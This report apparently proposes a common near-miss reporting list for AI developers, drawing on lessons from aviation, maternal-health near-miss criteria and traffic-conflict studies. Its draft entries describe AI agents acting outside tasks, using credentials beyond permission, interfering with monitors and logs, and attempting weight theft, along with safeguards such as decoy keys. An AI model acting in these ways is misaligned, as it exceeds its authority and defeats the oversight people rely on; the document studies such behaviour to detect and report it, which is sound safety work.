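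| | Events a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | 3,000 | 0.03 |
| Failed crane lifts | 30 | 0.30 |
| Total | 3,030 | 0.33 |

Halving the number of slips reduces total events by almost 50% but expected deaths by less than 5%. Halving the number of failed lifts reduces total events by only 0.5% but expected deaths by 45%. A manager who tracked only total events would wrongly conclude that the first programme was far more effective.

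Real figures show a similar split. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded workplace injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.5 per 100 full-time workers in 2011 to 2.8 in 2019, while the rate of fatal injuries was 3.5 per 100,000 workers in both years. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that in Finnish construction between 1977 and 1991, fatal accidents tended to be more common when other accidents were less common. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents did not have higher passenger death rates, and if anything had lower ones. This may be partly because safer organisations report more.

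In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. That rate mostly reflected events such as falls and cuts, so it was little help in judging whether a tower full of fuel might overflow.

Minor and serious events can still share causes if they are of the same kind, and Heinrich's own ratio was for similar accidents. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of near misses, damage and injuries in a confidential reporting system for British railways. Only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between the three groups. AI developers should likewise compare events of the same kind. They may learn something about successful logins with a stolen key from failed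 attempts, but they probably can't learn anything about either from a rise in rude chatbot replies.

### Four tests for a surrogate event

These cases suggest four tests for deciding whether an event is worth counting in place of a harm.

1. **It happens more often than the harm.** Otherwise people learn as slowly from it as they would from accidents. The events should be common enough for the group that shares the reports, even if a single company sees few.
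2. **It shares causes with the harm.** A change that makes the event more likely should also make the harm more likely. Heinrich's triangle fails here when people use it for events of different kinds.
3. **Every company can observe it alike.** Two people with the same logs or recordings should reach the same answer. The companies also need comparable ways to detect the event, because an agreed definition does not help if one of them keeps no record.
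4. **People can grade it.** A report should show how close the event came to harm and how bad that harm would have been. Otherwise trivial events can swamp the few that matter.

| Surrogate event | More frequent? | Shares causes? | Observed alike? | Graded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | Yes | Yes, except for reports that turn out to involve no hazard | Yes for the distance, no for the crew's opinion | Yes, in three grades |
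| ICAO serious incident | Yes for large airliners | Yes, if the investigator chooses a credible accident | Mostly for the list, only partly for the general test | Partly, because an incident is either serious or not |
| Nuclear precursor | Yes, though rare at any one plant | Yes, as far as the model of the plant is right | Mostly, though thresholds differ between plants | Yes, by probability of core damage |
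| Traffic conflict | Yes | Partly, and best for one type of crash at a time | Yes, with the same measure and threshold | Yes for closeness, but severity also needs speed |
| Minor workplace injury, as a guide to deaths | Yes | Often no | Partly, because companies record injuries differently | Only by the harm that occurred |

The tests can conflict. Raising the time-to-collision threshold from two seconds to four gives engineers more events, but the additional ones are further from a crash and more likely to be ordinary driving. Counting only critical near mid-air collisions makes each report matter more but leaves fewer reports, with only 37 in 2001.

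The hardest thing to establish is that near misses and accidents share causes. Road researchers can compare conflicts with crashes at dozens of junctions because crashes are common enough. Core damage is too rare for nuclear engineers to do the same, so they trace the remaining steps from an event to the accident and estimate the probability of each. For the most serious harms, AI developers are closer to the nuclear engineers' position. They could trace the steps by stating which harm they have in mind, what the agent had already done and which defences were left, without estimating the probability of each step.

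## How expert panels agreed on near-miss criteria

Competing AI developers would have to agree on which events to count and where to set each threshold. Doctors and road safety researchers have both tried to agree on such criteria across national borders. The doctors could check their criteria against deaths. AI developers can't yet check theirs against the worst harms they worry about, so they need to know which parts of the doctors' process depended on that check.

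### The Delphi method

In a Delphi survey, experts separately rate a list of items, see the group's ratings, and rate again until they reach a preset level of agreement. They answer questionnaires instead of meeting, which makes it harder for a forceful member to sway the others.

Tura, Stekelenburg and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation of the WHO maternal near miss tool*, used the method to adapt a World Health Organization (WHO) list of signs that a woman has nearly died during or soon after pregnancy. They wanted a version that would work in sub-Saharan Africa, and went through these steps:

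1. They chose a panel. They invited 102 people who had published on the subject in the region or whom those authors had suggested, and 58 agreed to take part.
2. They gathered candidate items: the WHO's 25 criteria and 12 more from other studies.
3. Panel members rated the importance of each item from 1 to 5 and could propose others. The organisers merged 31 proposals into 14.
4. The organisers reported the group's ratings back to the panel. Members knew who else was taking part but not who had given which rating.
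5. In a second round, members voted yes or no on each item. The organisers kept items with at least 70% support, dropped those below 60% and put the rest to a third vote.
6. They stopped after the third round, as planned, and dropped everything still below 70%.

Other surveys use different scales and thresholds. Suppose 50 experts score each item from 1 to 9, and the organisers keep an item if at least 75% of the experts score it 7 or higher. They would keep an item that 41 experts (82%) scored that high and drop one that only 37 (74%) did. Organisers need to set the rule before they see any ratings, because otherwise they could choose a threshold that keeps the items they like.

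Agreement can also rise without anyone changing their mind. If 33 of 50 experts support an item, agreement is 66%. If five opponents then drop out, the same 33 supporters make up 73% of the panel, and the item passes a 70% threshold. Organisers should therefore report how many people left between rounds. In Tura and colleagues' survey, 52 people completed the first round and 47 completed all three.

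A Delphi survey measures opinion, so agreement does not show that a criterion is valid. Fifty doctors could agree that a certain blood test result identifies women close to death, while hospital records could show that women with that result die no more often than others. Experts with the same training may share the same mistake. About three quarters of Tura and colleagues' panel were obstetricians, and four members had helped to write the WHO criteria they were rating.

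### The conflicting definitions before 2009

Doctors use the term "maternal near miss" for a woman who nearly died but survived a complication during pregnancy, childbirth or the 42 days after the pregnancy ended. Many of these women have suffered serious harm, so the "miss" refers only to death.

Maternal near misses are more common than maternal deaths, and staff may find them less threatening to review. *Applicability of the WHO Maternal Near Miss Criteria in a Low-Resource Setting*, which describes a test of the criteria in Tanzania, points out that a woman who survived can count as a "great save".

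The concept of maternal near miss dates from 1991. Researchers soon differed in how they identified cases, some using particular diseases or symptoms, some using treatments such as surgery or a transfusion, and some using organ failure. *Maternal near miss in the intensive care unit* reports very different rates for the three approaches.

| Basis of the definition | Near misses per 1,000 live births |
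|---|---|
| Signs and symptoms of disease | 27.8 |
| Organ dysfunction | 10.2 |
| Treatment, such as transfusion, surgery or dialysis | 2.1 |

The highest rate is 13 times the lowest, so a hospital could appear to have become far safer or far more dangerous just by changing its definition. Researchers who used the same approach also disagreed on details. *A population-based surveillance study on severe acute maternal morbidity (near-miss)* counted women in Campinas, Brazil, in 2005 who had received at least three units of blood, while the WHO later set the threshold at five.

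### Why the WHO chose organ dysfunction

A WHO working group settled on organ dysfunction as the basis of its definition. Two women with the same disease can be in very different danger, and treatment depends on a hospital's resources and its doctors' decisions. Organ dysfunction is a more direct sign that a woman is close to death. Cecatti, Souza and colleagues (2011), in *Pre-validation of the WHO organ dysfunction based criteria*, describe the usual path to death as an initial injury or illness, then inflammation throughout the body, then organ failure.

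The working group still had to choose cut-off points on a continuous scale of illness, and nobody knew the best ones. It reviewed earlier studies and the scoring systems that intensive care units use, reanalysed data from several countries and ran a small pilot. The list it published in 2009 has 25 criteria of three types.

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 11 | Shock; more than 40 or fewer than six breaths a minute; unconsciousness for more than 12 hours |
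| Laboratory | 8 | Very acidic blood (pH below 7.1); a very low platelet count; low blood oxygen for an hour |
| Treatment | 6 | Transfusion of at least five units of blood; dialysis for acute kidney failure; removal of the womb because of infection or bleeding |

A woman who meets any one of these criteria and survives counts as a near miss. The treatment criteria serve as evidence that an organ was failing, but they make the classification depend partly on the hospital's resources again.

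### How researchers tested the criteria

Cecatti and colleagues first applied most of the laboratory and treatment criteria to the records of 673 women in one Brazilian intensive care unit. All 18 women who died met at least one criterion, and so did 194 of the survivors.

They then assessed the survivors using an established score for organ failure. Of the 120 women with a failed organ by that score, 119 also met the WHO criteria. The exception was a diabetic woman whom doctors revived from a coma caused by low blood sugar well before the 12 hours that the WHO criterion requires. Another 75 women met the WHO criteria without having a failed organ, 74 of them only through the criteria based on treatment. Some may never have been close to death, but Cecatti and colleagues suggest that others may have been treated early enough to prevent organ failure. If so, the treatment criteria identified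 successful rescues.

#### The validation in Brazil

A larger study then tested the criteria in 27 Brazilian referral hospitals between July 2009 and June 2010. No independent test shows which survivors nearly died, so Souza, Cecatti and colleagues (2012), in *The WHO Maternal Near-Miss Approach and the Maternal Severity Index Model (MSI)*, reasoned that a near miss should resemble a death in everything except the outcome. They therefore assessed how well the criteria worked as a test for death. Women who met a criterion but lived were the test's false alarms, and these would be the near misses.

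| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Met at least one criterion | 140 | 770 |
| Met no criterion | 0 | 81,478 |

Every woman who died met at least one criterion, compared with 770 of the 82,248 survivors (0.94%). Women who died were therefore about 107 times as likely to meet a criterion as women who survived (the likelihood ratio).

This result is weaker than it seems, because some of the criteria describe the process of dying. For example, 102 of the 140 women who died had received cardiopulmonary resuscitation, which is one of the treatment criteria. Almost everyone who dies in a hospital has organ failure first, so criteria based on organ failure could hardly have missed many deaths.

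The number of criteria that each woman met is more informative. The following table combines the groups that Souza and colleagues reported.

| Criteria met | Women | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 402 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 148 | 3 | 2% |
| 3–4 | 131 | 20 | 15% |
| 5–9 | 172 | 75 | 44% |
| 10 or more | 57 | 42 | 74% |

The risk of death rose steeply with the number of criteria met, which is good evidence that the list measures severity. But 402 of the 770 near misses, just over half, met only one criterion, and nobody in that group died. Saying that all of these women "nearly died" is therefore an overstatement. However, women meet more criteria as their condition worsens, so the group with one criterion includes those whom doctors treated before they got worse.

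Souza and colleagues also used the deaths to learn how much weight each kind of criterion deserved. Their Maternal Severity Index estimates a woman's probability of death:

probability of death = eᴸ ÷ (1 + eᴸ)

L starts at −7.54 and rises by 0.309 for each criterion the woman meets. It rises by a further 4.209 if any of those criteria indicates cardiovascular failure and by 1.513 if any indicates respiratory failure. Four other adjustments cover factors such as cancer. For example, a woman who has needed a large transfusion and continuous drugs to support her circulation meets two criteria, one of them for cardiovascular failure. Her L is −2.71, and her estimated risk of death is 6%. If she is also in shock and on a ventilator, L is −0.58 and the risk is 36%.

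A hospital can add up these probabilities to get an expected number of deaths among its patients and compare it with the actual number. A hysterectomy lowers a patient's estimated probability of death, presumably because it often stops the bleeding or infection. A panel that graded criteria by how alarming they sounded might well have given hysterectomy a high score.

The hospitals were referral centres, which receive the sickest patients, and their maternal death rate was about three times Brazil's average. The weights may therefore not suit a small clinic. Even at these hospitals, the researchers had planned to study about 75,000 deliveries to find roughly 100 deaths and 600 near misses.

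### What happened when other countries used the list

The WHO began using the criteria more widely before the Brazilian results were available. *The world health organization multicountry survey on maternal and newborn health* (Souza, Gülmezoglu and colleagues, 2011) set out a plan to collect data on deaths, near misses and the quality of care. The survey ran from May 2010 to December 2011 at 359 health facilities in 29 countries across Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

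In each country, the organisers included the capital city and two randomly selected provinces. They chose up to seven facilities in each area, according to *Impact of stillbirths on international comparisons of preterm birth rates*, a later study that used the data. Trained staff copied details from medical records onto a standard form for two to four months.

For practical reasons, the survey included only facilities that handled at least 1,000 deliveries a year and could perform caesareans, which excluded the smallest clinics. It also followed women for at most seven days after birth instead of the 42 in the official definition, as *Provision of intensive care to severely ill pregnant women* explains. A woman who fell dangerously ill on the tenth day would be a near miss under the definition, but the survey would not count her. Its rates are therefore not directly comparable with those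 of a 42-day study, even though both used the same 25 criteria.

#### Tests that poorer hospitals lacked

Hospitals can't apply some of the WHO criteria for a maternal near miss if they lack the necessary equipment or supplies. A hospital that can't measure blood acidity can't identify a woman whose blood is too acidic, and one with only two units of blood can't give a patient the five units that the transfusion criterion requires. *Applicability of the WHO maternal near miss tool in sub-Saharan Africa* reviewed 15 studies with 227,077 participants in nine countries. Eight of the studies reported difficulties in applying the criteria, especially the transfusion threshold and the laboratory tests. Near-miss rates ranged from 4.4 per 1,000 live births across a population in South Africa to 198 in a rural private hospital in Nigeria, although differences between the patients probably account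 for part of that gap.

*Severe maternal outcomes in eastern Ethiopia* notes that hospitals in poor countries that used the list unchanged sometimes recorded almost as few near misses as deaths. *When getting there is not enough* (Oladapo, Adetoro and colleagues, 2015), a nationwide study of public referral hospitals in Nigeria, counted 1,451 near misses and 998 deaths, or about 1.5 near misses for each death, compared with 5.5 in the Brazilian hospitals.

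A low ratio could mean that the hospitals failed to detect many near misses, or that more of the women who became dangerously ill died. In either case, a hospital with few recorded near misses could be doing worse than one with many.

#### The adapted list

Tura and colleagues' panel kept 19 of the WHO's 25 criteria. These were all 11 clinical criteria, four of the eight laboratory criteria and four of the six treatment criteria. The panel added eight others, including eclampsia (seizures linked to high blood pressure in pregnancy), a ruptured womb, sepsis and severe malaria.

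Some items passed or failed by only a few votes. In the last round, 47 people voted, and an item needed 33 votes to pass. A low platelet count received 34 and stayed on the list, while dialysis received 31 and was dropped.

The panel did not agree on how much blood a woman must receive to count as a near miss. Of the 47 members, 18 preferred to count women who needed a transfusion, whether or not they received one, 16 chose five units and 14 chose two. Tura and colleagues set the published threshold at two units themselves, because blood is scarce in the region and earlier studies had used that threshold successfully. Their reasons are sensible and openly stated, but a reader who sees only the final list could mistake the least popular option for the panel's view.

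The changes made the list easier to use but had drawbacks. One rejected criterion was the continuous use of drugs to support circulation, which 101 of the 140 women who died in Brazil had received. This is a strong sign of danger, but only in hospitals that have the drugs. Some of the added criteria are diseases that the WHO classes as only potentially life-threatening, so the adapted list can include women who were less ill. Tura and colleagues recognised that the adapted list makes comparison with other regions harder, and called for researchers to test its accuracy.

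*The PROMISE study*, a research plan for Somaliland, includes another Delphi survey, with more than 30 experts, to adapt the criteria for use outside hospitals. Many women in poor countries have complications at home, where nobody can take a laboratory sample.

### "Did not reach the patient"

For patient safety in general, the WHO used a boundary that is easier to observe. It consulted experts through a Delphi survey when it developed its International Classification for Patient Safety. The classification covers events or circumstances that could have caused, or did cause, unnecessary harm to a patient. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, a study of emergency care for children, applies its three categories:

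- A near miss did not reach the patient.
- A no-harm incident reached the patient but caused no harm.
- A harmful incident reached the patient and caused harm.

Staff can usually establish whether a drug reached a patient without estimating how dangerous it was, but not everyone used this as the boundary for a near miss. *Perceptions of the general public and physicians regarding open disclosure in Korea* takes its definition of an incident from the WHO but cites the US Institute of Medicine in defining near misses as medical errors that resulted in no harm. Another Korean study, *Understanding nurses' experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*, defines them as errors that "occur to a patient" but do no harm because of luck or an appropriate intervention. These definitions classify two simple cases differently.

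| Event | WHO classification | Error that resulted in no harm | Error that occurred to a patient but did no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague catches the wrong drug before the patient gets it | Near miss | Near miss | Not a near miss, read literally |
| The patient takes the wrong drug and is unharmed | No-harm incident | Near miss | Near miss |

The WHO's boundary also leaves out how serious the event could have been. The study of children's emergency care counts incomplete paperwork as a near miss, so a missing entry on a form falls into the same category as a fatal dose that a nurse caught in time. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* criticises the WHO's scheme for not separating incidents that never posed a risk from those in which timely intervention prevented harm. The paper describes two other schemes, each with four no-harm categories, that record both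 whether the event reached the patient and whether someone intervened.

In reports on AI agents, the same two facts would separate the blocked request from the one that failed by luck.

### The traffic researchers at Malmö

Road safety researchers agreed on a definition and then tested whether they applied it the same way. General Motors developed the first formal method for counting traffic conflicts in 1967. It relied on evasive actions, and many later American studies looked for brake lights and lane changes. But drivers also brake when there is no danger, so these signs did not distinguish a close call from ordinary driving. Other countries developed their own methods over the following decade.

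At a workshop in Oslo in 1977, researchers from several countries agreed that a traffic conflict is an observable situation in which road users approach each other so closely in space and time that "a collision is imminent if their movements remain unchanged". The definition sets no time limit, in seconds, for "imminent". The US agencies also used "imminent" without a time limit when they defined a control near-miss in 2026.

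*The Malmö Study* (Grayson, Hydén and colleagues, 1984) reports a trial that compared national teams' methods. After a smaller trial in France in 1979, eight teams of observers met in Malmö, Sweden, in the summer of 1983. They watched the same three junctions at the same times, for three days each and 47.5 hours in all, using synchronised watches and a common form. Organisers filmed the traffic so that they could match the teams' reports of the same event.

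| Team | How its observers judged a conflict | Conflicts recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Time, distance and evasive action, combined in a table | 387 |
| Canada | Estimated post-encroachment time | 304 |
| Germany | Own judgement of the evasive action | 243 |
| Finland | Estimated time to collision | 229 |
| United States | Own judgement of the evasive action | 205 |
| Austria | Own judgement of the evasive action | 182 |
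| France | Own judgement of the evasive action | 156 |
| Sweden | Estimated time to collision | 93 |

#### How far the counts agreed

Together, the eight teams identified 973 different events, including two minor collisions. Only 111 of these, about 11%, were recorded by at least four teams. The reports in the table total 1,799, so on average fewer than two teams recorded each event.

Even teams with similar methods recorded different numbers of conflicts. The Finnish and Swedish teams both estimated the time to collision and treated 1.5 seconds as the limit for a serious conflict, yet the Finnish team recorded more than twice as many conflicts as the Swedish team. Counts varied partly because some teams recorded minor conflicts that they would normally ignore. Several teams were also working in unfamiliar conditions. For example, the French observers had no training in spotting conflicts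 with bicycles, which were rare in French traffic.

Grayson and colleagues found that when several teams recorded the same event, they tended to rank its severity similarly, and that most disagreement came from which events observers picked out. Observers also did not follow their instructions exactly. The Canadians' scores, for instance, were less closely related to measured post-encroachment times than expected. Trained observers seemed to share a general sense of danger that also depended on how close the road users came and whether one of them was on foot.

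#### Where the results were useful anyway

The teams agreed much more closely in their conclusions about the junctions than in their counts. Every team recorded the most conflicts at the same junction, which accounted for between 40% and 59% of each team's total. The six teams that wrote independent reports named the same main problem at each site. At the two junctions without traffic lights, it was vehicles crossing at right angles, and at the third it was left turns across oncoming traffic.

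The junction with the most conflicts averaged ten accidents a year, against 4.2 at the only other junction with reliable accident data. All eight teams ranked these two junctions in the correct order. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because guessing would get the order right half the time and the teams were all watching the same traffic. Grayson and colleagues call their study a calibration rather than a validation because it compares the methods with one another, not with accidents.

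Comparing totals from different teams would still have been misleading. If the British team had monitored one city and the Swedish team another, the city monitored by the British team might have seemed four times as dangerous even if the traffic was identical.

### What developers can copy without a known outcome

A panel can do most of this work without having seen the worst outcome. It can collect candidate events from existing guidance and incident reports, rate them under a rule it set in advance, and publish the votes. It should publish close votes too, as Tura and colleagues did.

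In that survey, Tura and colleagues asked members how important each criterion was for identifying near misses in the region. A low score for blood acidity could mean that a member thought it was a poor sign of danger, or that local hospitals could not measure it. Developers should change this question, and could ask an AI panel separately whether an event is a step towards serious harm and whether every company can record it. If an event is a step towards serious harm but some companies cannot record it, the remedy may be better monitoring.

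Just as the WHO based its criteria on organ dysfunction, developers could classify AI near misses by which controls the agent got past or tried to get past, and which remained. This would be better than classifying them by the agent's task, as doctors once did by disease, or by the safeguard that responded, as doctors did by treatment. Counting safeguard responses would make companies with few safeguards look safer, just as the transfusion criterion missed women in hospitals without blood.

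Before relying on a list, developers could repeat the Malmö exercise by giving several companies the same agent logs. They should measure separately whether reviewers find the same events and whether they grade them alike. The Malmö teams disagreed most about which events to pick out, and this would have gone unnoticed if they had been given preselected events.

Researchers cannot copy the Brazilian validation for a catastrophe that has never happened, because it relied on data from 140 deaths. Cecatti and colleagues' comparison with organ failure suggests a partial substitute: testing the list against a less severe outcome that does occur. By October 2026, developers had disclosed about 15 cases in which an agent's unauthorised actions reached an outside party. As such cases accumulate, researchers could check whether systems with more blocked attempts also have more successful intrusions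 per run. Fifteen cases are too few for a firm answer, and the companies would have to share how many runs their agents made. Even a clear result would link the near misses only to intrusions, and the link to anything worse would still rest on the panel's judgement.

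## Drafting a common list of near misses for AI developers

Most of the events that belong on a common list of AI near misses already appear in US federal guidance, state laws, industry proposals or research papers. The draft list below brings them together. No standards body, government or company has adopted it, and its numerical thresholds are placeholders for an expert panel to replace.

### What happened when researchers tested reporting triggers

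In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and tried them on ten incidents. For each incident, they asked which criterion would have applied and what evidence was available at different times. The criteria led them to escalate five, issue an alert about two and discard three.

One criterion resembles a near-miss rule because it covers narrowly averted incidents that reveal a weakness other systems share. It led to an alert about Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, although little harm had followed. Security researchers had needed less than three minutes to get into an exposed Moltbook database holding about 1.5 million access tokens. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, which the authorities disrupted, did not meet the first criterion because nobody had confirmed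 that AI played any part. A developer that waits for proof of the cause could discard near misses in the same way.

Gomez and colleagues concluded that better triggers alone would not help much. Triggers depend on definitions, and both depend on someone having the data.

Missing definitions caused problems even when the harm was obvious. Users of xAI's model Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. On a five-level severity scale, this case reached level 3 in several categories but never level 4, the level that triggered escalation. Psychological harm to chatbot users scored the same way. The scale had no descriptions that fitted distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, and no rule for combining categories. Gomez and colleagues still escalated both cases after grouping the individual events, so they seem to have relied on their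 own judgement.

The data problem is harder to fix. A developer may see its model help someone work on a weapon but not see what that person does next, while the people who could assess the harm never see the conversation. Some patterns appear only when several developers combine their data. Even combined data would not have exposed one cluster of Russian influence campaigns, which intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors identified from other evidence.

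Ten incidents are a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues applied criteria they had written themselves. Other assessors might have reached different answers. Still, the results support a list of events that developers can find in their own records, with definitions that don't depend on what happened afterwards.

### The six entries

The list has two levels of reporting. Developers count every event that matches an entry and share the totals, along with the number of agent runs. They write an individual report only when an event crosses the entry's threshold.

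| Entry | Triggering event | Threshold for an individual report | Published basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action outside the task | An agent tries to do something that its instructions do not cover and that would affect people, money, data or equipment outside its workspace | The action took effect, or only chance stopped it | NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised messages, payments and control of machinery as examples of control incidents |
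| 2. Interference with oversight | An agent tries to disable, alter or mislead a monitor, log or shutdown mechanism | Every attempt | The deception category in California's SB 53 |
| 3. Access beyond permission | An agent tries to use a credential, connection or system that its operator has not let it use | The first safeguard did not stop it, or the target belonged to someone else | NIST, NSA and CISA on limiting access; the SAFE draft on other organisations' systems |
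| 4. Safeguard not working | A required safeguard is off or faulty while a model or agent runs behind it | An agent did something that the safeguard should have stopped or recorded, or the gap lasted over an hour | The Vanguard USA on the federal advice about control failures and monitor outages |
| 5. Late detection of misuse | A user gets prohibited help with a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack | The developer took more than 24 hours to notice | Gomez and colleagues, who escalate help with such weapons before any harm |
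| 6. Failed theft of weights | A person or agent tries to copy a model's weights without permission and fails | The attempt reached a system that stores the weights | NIST, NSA and CISA on routes for copying weights; New York's original RAISE Act |

Entries 3 and 4 appear in full further on. The other four need these exclusions and evidence.

| Entry | Exclusions | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
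| 1. Action outside the task | Poor work within the task, such as faulty code in the right file | The instructions, the agent's steps and any effect outside the workspace |
| 2. Interference with oversight | Tests that set out to elicit deception | A copy of the logs that the agent could not reach, and the monitor's settings before and after |
| 5. Late detection of misuse | Requests that the model refused, and testing that the developer approved | The times of the model's reply, its detection and the developer's response; the conversation itself, in restricted storage |
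| 6. Failed theft of weights | Routine scans of the developer's public websites | Access records, the identity used and the amount of data that left |

A developer may not know whether an event under entry 5 was a near miss. If a model helped a user with a weapon three weeks ago, the developer may be unable to tell whether the user acted on that help. The developer should report the event anyway and correct the report if harm comes to light. The shared version of the report should leave out the model's reply because it could help someone else who wants such a weapon.

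Some events will match several entries. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public records of agent-related events and sorted them using a security industry list of ten risks. Of the 451 records within that list's scope, 350 matched more than one risk. Developers should therefore file one report under the entry that describes the first thing to go wrong and tag any others. For example, if a gateway is off, and an agent then uses a forbidden key and erases the log, the report belongs under entry 4 with tags for entries 2 and 3. The event counts once in the company's total, and it needs an individual report because every attempt to interfere with oversight does.

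### Grading severity

All six entries can share one two-part scale. A letter records how close the event came to harm, using the remaining-defences test from aviation, and a number records the worst realistic outcome.

| Closeness | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A: at least two independent safeguards worked or remained in reserve | 1: damage within the developer's own systems that staff could undo |
| B: one safeguard worked or remained in reserve | 2: loss of other people's data, money or services, or permanent damage to the developer's systems |
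| C: only chance prevented the outcome | 3: deaths, serious damage to critical infrastructure or loss of a model's weights |

Suppose an agent tries to open a customer database with a key it found. If a gateway blocks the attempt and is the only safeguard, the grade is B2. If there is no gateway and the attempt fails because the key has expired, the grade is C2, and the company has far more to fix than in the first case.

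The letter and number should stay separate. Multiplying them would give the same score to an A3 event (a remote chance of a disaster) and a C1 event (a narrow escape from a nuisance). When engineers don't know how many safeguards remained, they should assign a C until they find out, so that poor record-keeping doesn't improve a company's grades.

### Entry 3 in full: an agent uses access beyond its permission

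| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Triggering event | An agent tries to use a password, key, account, network connection or computer system that its operator has not permitted it to use. The attempt counts whether or not it succeeds. |
| Setting | Training, testing, internal use and use by customers |
| Counting rule | One event for each target in each run, however often the agent retries. Totals are per 1,000 runs and show separately how many attempts a safeguard stopped, how many failed by chance and how many succeeded. |
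| Threshold for an individual report | Any of these: the attempt got past the first safeguard; no safeguard was in place; the target belonged to another organisation; or agents made the same kind of attempt in at least ten runs within 30 days |
| Exclusions | The operator had approved the access. Engineers had planted a fake key to see whether the agent would use it, and the key could not open anything real. |
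| Evidence | The agent's instructions and permissions; each request and response, including rejected ones; gateway and identity records; the model version; and what the target contained |
| Suspected cause | The agent's own choice, unclear instructions, an attacker, or unknown |
| Severity | A letter and a number from the common scale |

If an agent tries the same key 40 times in one run and the gateway blocks every attempt, the company counts one event and writes no individual report. If agents do this in 12 runs in a month, the company writes one report that gives the number of runs.

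The exclusion for planted keys does not cover decoys placed where no agent should be able to go. Federal guidance also suggests using these decoys, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An agent that touches one has already left its permitted area, so the event counts.

Developers need to record evidence before they know they will need it. An AI system may behave differently when engineers repeat a task under similar conditions, and participants in NIST's May workshop said this makes incidents hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers also need to keep their logs long enough. TechRadar cites a case from 2026 that went undetected for 72 days, by which time a company that deletes its logs after a month would have had nothing left to examine.

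A company could lower its count by giving agents wider permissions, because an agent that may use everything can't exceed its access. The draft could prevent this by counting any access the task did not require, which would match the federal advice to limit agents to what they need. But reviewers would sometimes disagree about what each task required. A simpler remedy is to report, next to the count, how many agents had access to the open internet or real customer data.

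### Entry 4 in full: a safeguard fails or is not running

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Triggering event | A required safeguard is off, misconfigured or not recording while a model or agent that it should control is running. |
| Required safeguards | Monitors, logs, limits on network access, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms, plus any others in the company's written safety plan |
| Counting rule | One event for each continuous gap, with its length and the number of runs that took place during it |
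| Threshold for an individual report | Any of these: an agent did something that the safeguard should have stopped or recorded; the gap lasted more than an hour; or the company cannot tell what happened because records are missing |
| Exclusions | No model or agent was running. A backup took over at once and did the same job. |
| Evidence | When the safeguard last passed a test; when and how staff found the fault; recent changes to its settings; the runs during the gap; and which other safeguards were working |
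| Suspected cause | Human error, a software fault, an agent's interference, an attacker, or unknown |
| Severity | A letter and a number from the common scale |

Strictly speaking, a monitor that is off is only a hazard until something goes wrong while it is off. The entry includes these monitoring gaps because a company without a working monitor may never learn whether anything went wrong.

The five named safeguards come from a federal list, summarised by the National Law Review, of what operators should check before they restart agents after an incident. A fixed minimum is necessary because, if the entry covered only the safeguards in each company's own plan, a company could avoid reports by promising very little in its plan.

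The number of runs is the most useful figure in this entry because other companies can use it to estimate the exposure. Suppose a company makes 500 agent runs an hour and its gateway fails at a random moment. If engineers test the gateway once a week, the fault will last 84 hours on average, or 42,000 runs. If one run in 100 includes an attempt to reach an outside system, about 420 attempts will occur while the gateway isn't working. Daily tests would reduce the average duration of the fault to 12 hours and the number of attempts to about 60.

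Companies that test their safeguards often will find more faults, so readers should look at the total number of exposed runs before the number of gaps. A company with 20 gaps of five minutes has had less exposure than one with a single gap of a week.

### Choices that a drafter has to make

#### Attempts or only partial successes

Counting only partial successes as near misses would keep reports few and serious, but it would also hide a change in an agent's behaviour until a safeguard failed.

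The Agent Incident Registry shows how records become skewed when failed attempts go unreported. It has 92 records of safety failures in which no attacker was involved, and 87 of them caused real harm. This does not mean that 95% of agents' mistakes do harm, because Kumar and colleagues had to rely on public disclosures, and organisations seldom publish cases in which a control worked.

The objection to counting attempts is that there could be too many. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports research by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, in which coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks. If one command in 10,000 had exceeded an agent's permissions, there would have been 128 such events. Software could easily count them, but engineers could not investigate each one properly. The draft therefore asks for totals of all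 attempts and individual reports only on the few that got further. Interference in oversight is the exception, and even failed attempts are reported individually because they undermine the other records.

#### One report per run or per pattern

Filing a separate report for every run would repeat the same facts many times. Kumar and colleagues faced a similar problem with public sources and merged 115 duplicates from 602 candidate records. They enter an attack campaign in their registry once, however many victims it had.

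Counting each fault only once keeps a frequently reported fault from dominating the total, but it makes a fault that affects many runs look the same as one that affects few. If company A has one fault that affects 300 runs and company B has three faults that affect one run each, B appears to have three times as many problems. The draft therefore asks for one report per fault, with the number of runs in a separate field.

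Companies also need a rule for deciding which incidents belong to a pattern. Gomez and colleagues group incidents that occur within a set period and share a technical, capability-related or contextual cause. They borrowed the idea from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial companies to combine computer incidents with the same root cause. Engineers may not know the cause early in an investigation, so they could first group events by observable features (the same entry, the same kind of target and the same safeguard) and then split or merge the reports later.

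#### Events that an attacker caused

The OECD and the SAFE draft would include these events, but the US agencies leave them out, so a company must first establish whether an attacker was involved.

Gomez and colleagues considered using intent as a criterion but decided against it, arguing that officials can rarely determine intent when they first assess an incident and don't need to know it to decide whether to escalate. The World Health Organization likewise requires countries to report certain outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. In the article that Lebanon24 relays, BeyondTrust's expert similarly says that an investigator starts with an identity, its permissions and a list of actions, and usually doesn't know the agent's intent.

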